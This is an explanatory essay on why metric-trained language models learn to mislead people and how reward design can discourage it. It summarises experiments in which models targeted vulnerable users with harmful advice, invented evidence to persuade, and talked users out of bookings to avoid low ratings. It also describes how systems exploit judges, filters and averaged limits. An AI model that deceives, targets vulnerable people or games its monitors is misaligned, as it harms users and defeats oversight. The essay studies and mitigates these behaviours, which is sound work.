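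If a chatbot gives harmful advice to every vulnerable user and nobody else, and 2% of users are vulnerable, only 2% of its conversations are harmful. A random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of containing no harmful ones. A reviewer who finds one or two may take them for occasional mistakes, since most of the sample looks fine.

General tests are even less likely to find the problem, because their questions usually come without the notes that trigger it. Williams and colleagues found that the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original on standard tests of toxic language and of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data made the tests more misleading, because it improved the scores without much reducing the harm in the therapy task, even when the examples made up as much as 75%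 of the data.

Reading the model's reasoning would not necessarily have helped either. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A reviewer might have read this as poor judgement and missed the pattern across users. Comparing the model's replies to different kinds of users would be a better check. The researchers did this by changing only the description of the user's character.

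#### How well the system must recognise people

The descriptions in the main experiment made vulnerable users fairly obvious, so the researchers tried other clues. When half the users were vulnerable and liked red, and the other half liked blue, the chatbot learned to use this arbitrary difference. It also learned to distinguish the groups by their messages alone, but it needed a second exchange with the user when the differences were subtle.

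In the hardest version, vulnerable users and other users started with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart from what they said later. It gave harmful advice in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Half the users were vulnerable, so vulnerable users made up 79% of those who received harmful advice. The ability to tell the groups apart would be much less useful if vulnerable users were rare. If they were only 2% of users and the chatbot gave harmful advice at the same rates, they would make up about 7% of those who received it.

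In the invitation example, the misleading message gains 55 percentage points with a trusting person and loses 15 with anyone else. Sending it therefore raises the expected outcome when the chance that the person is trusting exceeds 15/70, or about 21%. Recognition as accurate as in the hardest version would be enough if half the people on the list were trusting, but not if only 2% were. Targeting a small minority requires quite reliable clues, which a company with detailed customer records is more likely to have than a small association.

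These experiments show that a model can learn a targeting strategy through training when one exists, but they can't establish how many real people would reward a chatbot for misleading them, because the researchers decided how each simulated group would respond. The general pattern appeared in several models, including one with 27 billion parameters, but the researchers did not test it on real users, partly for ethical reasons.

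### Costs that fall on somebody else

People who feel cheated may ignore the next invitation. Suppose the false claim about investors brings in 37 extra acceptances for this workshop, but each later workshop gets 20 fewer. After two more workshops the association has lost 40 acceptances, more than the 37 it gained, so honest invitations would have worked better. But if the organiser scores the system on this workshop alone, L is zero and the lie still raises the system's score.

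No experiment with language models has compared systems that face such later consequences with systems that don't. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but the training became unstable and did not produce much more harmful behaviour than training over one or two turns. Even stable training would have covered only single conversations, whereas a bad reputation develops over months.

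A system can also avoid the penalty for a misleading message by sending it in somebody else's name. An invitation from a respected local baker may persuade people who would ignore one from the association, so B rises. If the invitation proves misleading, recipients may blame the baker, and the system's score doesn't fall.

A lawsuit against LinkedIn illustrates both effects. In *Perkins v. Linkedin Corp* (Koh, 2014), a US federal judge considered a complaint that LinkedIn had collected email addresses from members' contact lists and repeatedly invited those contacts to join. A later order in the case, *Perkins et al v. LinkedIn Corporation*, describes the allegation that reminder emails used members' names and likenesses to endorse LinkedIn's services.

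Insurance Journal's *Judge Allows Lawsuit Against LinkedIn Over Use of Email Addresses* (2014) reports that the judge found members had agreed to the first invitation but not to the two reminders sent if a contact ignored it. She reasoned that the reminders could damage members' reputations, because contacts might think the members themselves were sending spam or were "unable to take the hint". Any contact who joined after the third email added to LinkedIn's membership, even though other contacts might be annoyed and think less of the friend who seemed to have sent it.

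LinkedIn also had a reason to send repeated emails. *LinkedIn Lawsuit Again Shows Personal Relationships Can Have Commercial Value*, a law firm's commentary, reports that the judge quoted company executives as saying that people need to get 3.2 emails before they sign up. If that figure was right, LinkedIn would have lost many new members by stopping after one unanswered invitation.

The orders decided whether the lawsuit could continue, so they don't establish that the members' allegations were true. They also don't compare invitations sent in a member's name with invitations sent in LinkedIn's own. The case shows how a company can gain sign-ups while its members bear the harm, but it doesn't show how many sign-ups came from using members' names. People designed these emails, so the case also doesn't show whether a trained language model would find the same tactic.

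### How strong the evidence is

Lying can increase when recipients resist by demanding more evidence but can't check it, as with Wei and colleagues' stubborn juror. Competition could expose false claims or reward them. El and Zou's experiment doesn't show which, because every seller in it had a rival.

The table rates how well the evidence supports each condition as a cause of misleading messages that raise the outcome. "Theory only" means that no experiment described here varied the condition.

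| Condition | Best evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient can't check the claim before deciding | Hidden booking errors (Williams and colleagues) and hidden product features (Liang and colleagues) | Moderate: false claims became common, but no recipients could check |
| The count comes before the truth is known | Feedback before and after customers learned the truth (Liang and colleagues) | High for satisfaction ratings, moderate for acceptances |
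| The system can recognise people who are easy to mislead | Training with 2% vulnerable users (Williams and colleagues) | Moderate: clear results, but only with simulated users |
| Recipients overestimate the system's honesty | Calculation from measured rates of false claims | Theory only |
| The system bears no later cost | Calculation of acceptances lost at later workshops | Theory only |
| The system can borrow somebody else's trust | Reminder emails in *Perkins v. Linkedin Corp* | Low: one lawsuit, with no comparison |
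| Recipients demand strong evidence but can't check it | Stubborn and neutral jurors (Wei and colleagues) | Moderate: a direct comparison, but only with simulated jurors |
| Several senders compete | Economic models of disclosure | Theory only |

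## Changing the metric or the reward to discourage misleading messages

An organiser can't make every shopkeeper check every claim, but she decides what the system's score depends on. She can base the score on a later event, deduct points for bad messages, control which examples the system learns from, or stop rewarding the system for changing people's beliefs.

### Charging for regret

Counting the guests in the room on Saturday morning does not discourage the false claim that investors will attend, because the count includes guests who believed it. The score has to reflect what guests think afterwards, as it did for the shopping assistants trained on later feedback.

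Suppose the organiser gives one point for each acceptance and later deducts L points for each guest who regrets coming. She learns of any given regret with probability s. An acceptance won by a lie, which the guest later regrets, is then worth

1 − sL

on average, so it stops paying when L exceeds 1/s. If she hears about one regret in four, L must be above 4.

A larger penalty can bring the metric into line with the true goal. Suppose unsuited guests regret coming and suited guests don't. A suited guest is worth 1 point and an unsuited guest 1 − sL. If L is 2/s, or 8 when s is 0.25, an unsuited guest is worth −1, the value the organiser originally gave such guests. On average, the honest campaign then scores 25 and the campaign about investors scores −8, the same as on the true goal.

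Luck matters a lot when few regrets are reported. With L at 5, the misleading campaign scores lower on average, 22 points to about 29, but it still wins about a third of the time. With L at 8, it wins about 7% of the time. Getting more regrets reported would be better than raising the penalty further, because a large penalty also magnifies the effect of mistaken complaints. With L at 8, if one suited guest in ten complains about something irrelevant, such as the parking, a suited guest is worth an average of only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 points. If more than one in eight complain, the system does best by inviting nobody.

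The system can also gain by preventing complaints. If it can lower s from 0.25 to 0.1, a lie again raises its score, by 0.2 points, even with L at 8. For example, it might write to guests on Sunday to say that the investors had cancelled at the last minute. The booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained did something similar when it talked users out of booking. A user who no longer wanted a ticket would not give it a low rating for failing to get one.

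The organiser can protect s by choosing guests at random and phoning them herself. The Sunday message could still change what they tell her, so she should also bar the system from writing to guests between the workshop and her call.

### Penalising the message

A penalty on the message itself can be applied before the outcome is known. Wei and colleagues tested such a penalty on their prosecutor models, along with some milder measures.

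The researchers first gave the prosecutor instructions that defined all 42 persuasion techniques and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reward training, these instructions cut the number of misaligned techniques per case by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers then had some models also imitate 614 transcripts that contained no misaligned techniques. The reductions were 19.2% for Qwen3-4B and 27.2% for Qwen3-8B when the model itself had written the transcripts, and 45.1% and 16.4% when a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, had written them.

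Training on the juror's belief alone then undid most of this, although models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others. In one transcript, the prosecutor listed in its reasoning the permitted techniques it would use, but then its argument gave a letter a date that appears nowhere in the evidence. The model wasn't penalized for ignoring the instructions, because the reward didn't depend on them.

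Wei and colleagues next subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned technique that a judge found in the prosecutor's messages. The table shows the results after 200 training steps. All four versions also received the guidance.

| Model | Clean examples before training | Fall in misaligned techniques | Gain in belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 56.7% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | From GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1% | 31.0% |
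| Qwen3-8B | None | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | From GPT-5.4-mini | 60.5% | 48.5% |

The penalty discouraged misleading messages where guidance had failed to, but it also made the models less persuasive. Without it, 100 steps of training had raised the belief shift by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. Some of this loss was desirable because that part of the persuasion had come from invented evidence.

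In the case of the sailor's stolen clothes, the version of Qwen3-4B trained with both the penalty and the clean examples persuaded the juror honestly. It didn't mention a handwritten confession or a surveillance video, and argued from the clothes found under a bed and the defendants' denials. The juror's belief in guilt rose to 35% after the first message and 82% after the second, which was enough to convict. The researchers chose this single transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often honest arguments succeed.

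A fixed penalty deters fabrication least when the honest arguments are weakest. Once the juror is at 82%, a fabrication can add at most 0.18 to the reward, which is less than the penalty of 0.3. If the honest evidence leaves the juror at 45%, a fabrication that takes her to 95% adds 0.5, for a net gain of 0.2 after the penalty. The penalty is also the same for one fabrication as for six, because the judge marks only whether each technique appears.

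This may partly explain why the penalty reduced coercive techniques, such as telling the juror what to believe, more than it reduced distortions of the facts. An organiser would face the same difficulty. A lie about investors helps most with people the workshop doesn't suit, because an honest invitation fails to persuade them.

The penalty made the models misbehave less, but it did not make them noticeably better at spotting fabrications. Similarly, training them to spot fabrications had barely changed their behaviour.

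### The judge is another metric

Penalising misleading messages requires a judge to detect them, and training can exploit the judge's mistakes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns that training against a monitor could lead to evasive behaviour. As with regret, if the judge catches a lie with probability s, the penalty must exceed the lie's gain divided by s to deter it, and training favours wording that lowers s.

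In the prosecutor experiments, the same model played the juror, decided which techniques to penalise and counted them in the final results. If the prosecutors had learned a kind of distortion that this model misses, the reported count would still have fallen. The human check of the model's verdicts is fairly reassuring, since some of the transcripts came from penalised models halfway through training. But the reviewers saw the verdicts before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

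The judge's instructions leave at least one gap. They define a fabrication as an invented person, object, document, date or number, and exclude claims that something is absent, such as that no witness saw an event. The judge could still count such a claim as misrepresentation if it distorted an item on the list. An organiser who copied these rules would catch the invented investors but might miss a false claim that no other course in town covers bookkeeping. Adding more judges with the same instructions would not close the gap.

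### Scoring what the recipient ends up believing

A different kind of penalty depends on the recipient's beliefs instead of the sender's statements. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the house-viewing game that Wei and colleagues later borrowed. Its measure, called belief misalignment, compares the buyer's beliefs about the house with the facts before and after the conversation, and divides the increase in total error by the number of messages the seller sent.

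Suppose a house buyer thinks each of five features has a 50% chance of being present. Her error is 0.5 on each, or 2.5 in total. If the seller convinces her that the house has a garage when it doesn't, her error on the garage rises to 1 and her total error to 3. The error is the same whether the seller lied outright or hinted, so the measure can detect a slanted message that contains no false sentence.

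Belief misalignment also agreed with people's judgments better than four other measures did, such as the share of false statements. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment and between 0.58 and 0.74 with the other measures.

The researchers then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to keep belief misalignment low. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment score fell from 0.42 to 0.11. Their headline reduction of 77.6% is relative to the standard instruction-tuned version of the model, which scored 0.49. The seller's average task reward fell from 0.52 to 0.40, a loss of nearly a quarter. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as no significant sacrifice, but a business might well object.

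A simpler method, training a model to imitate a filtered set of conversations, did better on this trade-off. That model scored 0.25 on belief misalignment and kept its task reward at 0.52. Telling a model to be truthful was unreliable. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model given such instructions scored 0.33, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.75, worse than any of the trained models.

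The measure adds up errors across features, so a true statement can offset a lie. If the seller lies about the garage and then truthfully mentions that the street is quiet, the buyer's error rises by 0.5 on the garage and falls by 0.5 on the street. The total doesn't change, so the seller isn't penalized for the lie. Counting only the features on which the buyer ends up further from the truth would fix this.

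It also requires a list of facts to compare beliefs with. The organiser could write one for the workshop's topics, hours, price and speakers. But she couldn't include whether the workshop suits each shopkeeper, which is what the shopkeeper most needs to know.

### Filtering what the system learns from

Williams and colleagues tested several versions of their filter, which removed harmful conversations from the training data instead of penalising them. In one version, GPT-4o-mini answered a general question about harm, and in another it applied a written set of principles. In a third, it rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers removed conversations rated above 2. They also tried keeping the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do.

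Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour and worked better than adding safety examples, which mostly just improved the model's test scores. But no version was best in every task, and combining the stricter rating with the negative examples did not give the full benefit of both.

The booking chatbot got round its filter by discouraging users from booking. In the therapy task, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to give harmful advice. It learned this from borderline conversations that the filter had passed as harmless, probably because the researchers picked the highest-rated conversations from those that remained. If users give higher ratings the more a chatbot encourages them to drink, the highest-rated remaining conversations are the ones just below the filter's limit. Each round of training then moves the chatbot towards that limit, and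 evidently beyond it.

An organiser could use a filter for the narrower purpose of removing every invitation that mentions investors. This would be easy and reliable because she knows in advance that the claim about investors is false. But she should expect the system to find the most persuasive claim that her filter doesn't block.

### Removing the reward for changing beliefs

All of these measures try to reduce what the system gains from a false belief, but still leave it something to gain. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a method that tries to remove the gain altogether. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, and gives people's political beliefs as a possible example. The method stops rewarding the system for any effect that passes through the delicate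 part.

In one of their examples, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points, but a person is standing on it, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary robot pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific robot calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so it has no incentive to push them and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

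For invitations, the delicate part is the recipient's belief. Let a be the invitation the system sends and B(a) the belief that it produces. The ordinary reward is R(a, B(a)). The path-specific reward is

R(a, B(a₀)),

where a₀ is a default invitation, such as the secretary's plain notice. Suppose a shopkeeper has a 20% chance of accepting after the plain notice and a 60% chance after the false mention of investors. The system earns 0.2 in both cases, because the reward is calculated with the belief that the plain notice would have given her. If it adds a simpler reply form, and the form alone would raise her chance of accepting from 20% to 25%, it earns 0.25.

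This change removes the incentive to inform people accurately along with the incentive to lie. If the system accurately explains that the workshop covers the tax form a shopkeeper is struggling with, her chance of accepting may also rise to 60%, but the system still earns 0.2. This is a serious drawback because the main purpose of an invitation is to inform.

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested a path-specific objective in a small game. One player sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a signal, and the other bets on the number. The sender usually earns a reward when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it could earn more by causing a particular wrong bet. The sender learned nothing under the path-specific objective, which didn't reward it for influencing the bet, because it had no other way to earn a reward.

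An alternative called shielding starts with a sender known to be honest. Whenever training finds a better-scoring strategy, a checker tests it for deception in every possible situation, and the sender adopts it only if it passes. In this game and one other, shielding found the best honest strategy.

The researchers could test every situation because the game has only six. If a system knows 20 yes-or-no facts about each recipient, there are more than a million combinations, and the researchers acknowledge that larger problems might need sampling. Their definition of deception also requires that the sender doesn't believe the false claim, so a prosecutor that accepted its own fabrications, as some of Wei and colleagues' models did, would not count as deceptive.

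Farquhar and colleagues point out that a designer using path-specific objectives needs a diagram of what causes what, some way to observe beliefs, and usually a simulation. Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent accidental influence. In their simulated recommender, users came to like whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy, but it couldn't stop it, because even random recommendations caused some drift.

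The organiser could get part of the benefit without modelling anybody's beliefs by letting the system choose only the recipients and sending them all the secretary's plain notice. The system could then raise acceptances by finding people who want to come, but not by rewording the offer. She would lose the honest explanation about the tax form, and the system could still select the regulars.

### A limit on dishonesty or a weight on honesty

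If the system does write the invitations, the organiser must decide how to include honesty in the score. The obvious method, averaging honesty with the acceptance rate, can still give a misleading invitation a higher score than an honest one. Suppose honesty is the share of an invitation's claims that are true. An honest invitation has an acceptance rate of 0.35 and an honesty score of 1, which average 0.675. An invitation with one false claim among five has an acceptance rate of 0.72 and an honesty score of 0.8, which average 0.76.

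The honest invitation scores higher only if honesty has more than 65% of the total weight. Even then, the system could add five true but trivial claims to the misleading invitation, such as details about the coffee and the car park. Only one claim in ten would then be false, and honesty would need more than 79% of the weight. In a weighted average, a large enough gain in acceptances can outweigh a lie unless honesty has nearly all the weight.

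With a constraint, the system instead maximises acceptances only among policies that keep false claims below a limit, so extra acceptances can't make up for exceeding it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes an established version, Safe RLHF, which learns separate scores for helpfulness and harm, then maximises expected helpfulness while keeping expected harm below a set level.

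Training often enforces such a limit with a penalty whose weight changes. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) adjusts the weight after every training step, depending on whether the measured rate of harmful answers is over the limit. An organiser who used this method would choose the rate of false claims she can tolerate, rather than how many acceptances to deduct for each one. This matters when the system improves, because a fixed penalty of 40 acceptances deters a lie that gains 37 but not one that gains 60. An adjustable penalty would keep rising until it deterred both.

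Wei and colleagues define aligned persuasion as the largest shift in belief at an acceptable level of alignment, which makes alignment a constraint. But they trained their prosecutors with a fixed penalty of 0.3, so a fabrication that is persuasive enough can earn more reward than it loses to the penalty.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the adjustable penalty only trades one aim against the other and doesn't guarantee a result that is both safe and optimal. Its own method penalizes expected harm only above the limit, at a fixed rate. An honest system would therefore lose no points, while a system over the limit would lose more the further it went. The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh what the system gains from the extra harm.

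These methods target harmful answers, and an experiment would have to show whether they restrain misleading invitations equally well. One predictable problem is that the limit applies to the average across answers, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* acknowledges, because enforcing it on every answer would make training brittle. If the organiser allows 2% of invitations to mislead, and 2% of her list is credulous, the system can mislead every credulous person and stay within the limit. A separate limit for each group of recipients she can identify would work better, but she may not be able to identify the credulous ones.

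A limit can also be too strict given the judge's error rate. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of honest invitations, no ordinary invitation policy can meet a 2% limit. An adjustable penalty would then keep growing until the system wrote invitations that contained almost no claims. *Safety as a Budget* adds a second budget, for refusals of harmless requests, to guard against a similar failure. The organiser could likewise require each invitation to state the workshop's main topics.

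A judge that is too lenient lets the system send more misleading invitations than the budget is meant to allow, because the budget applies to the rate the judge reports. If the judge misses half of all misleading invitations, a 2% limit allows a true rate of 4%, and training rewards the system for finding more of the kind the judge misses.
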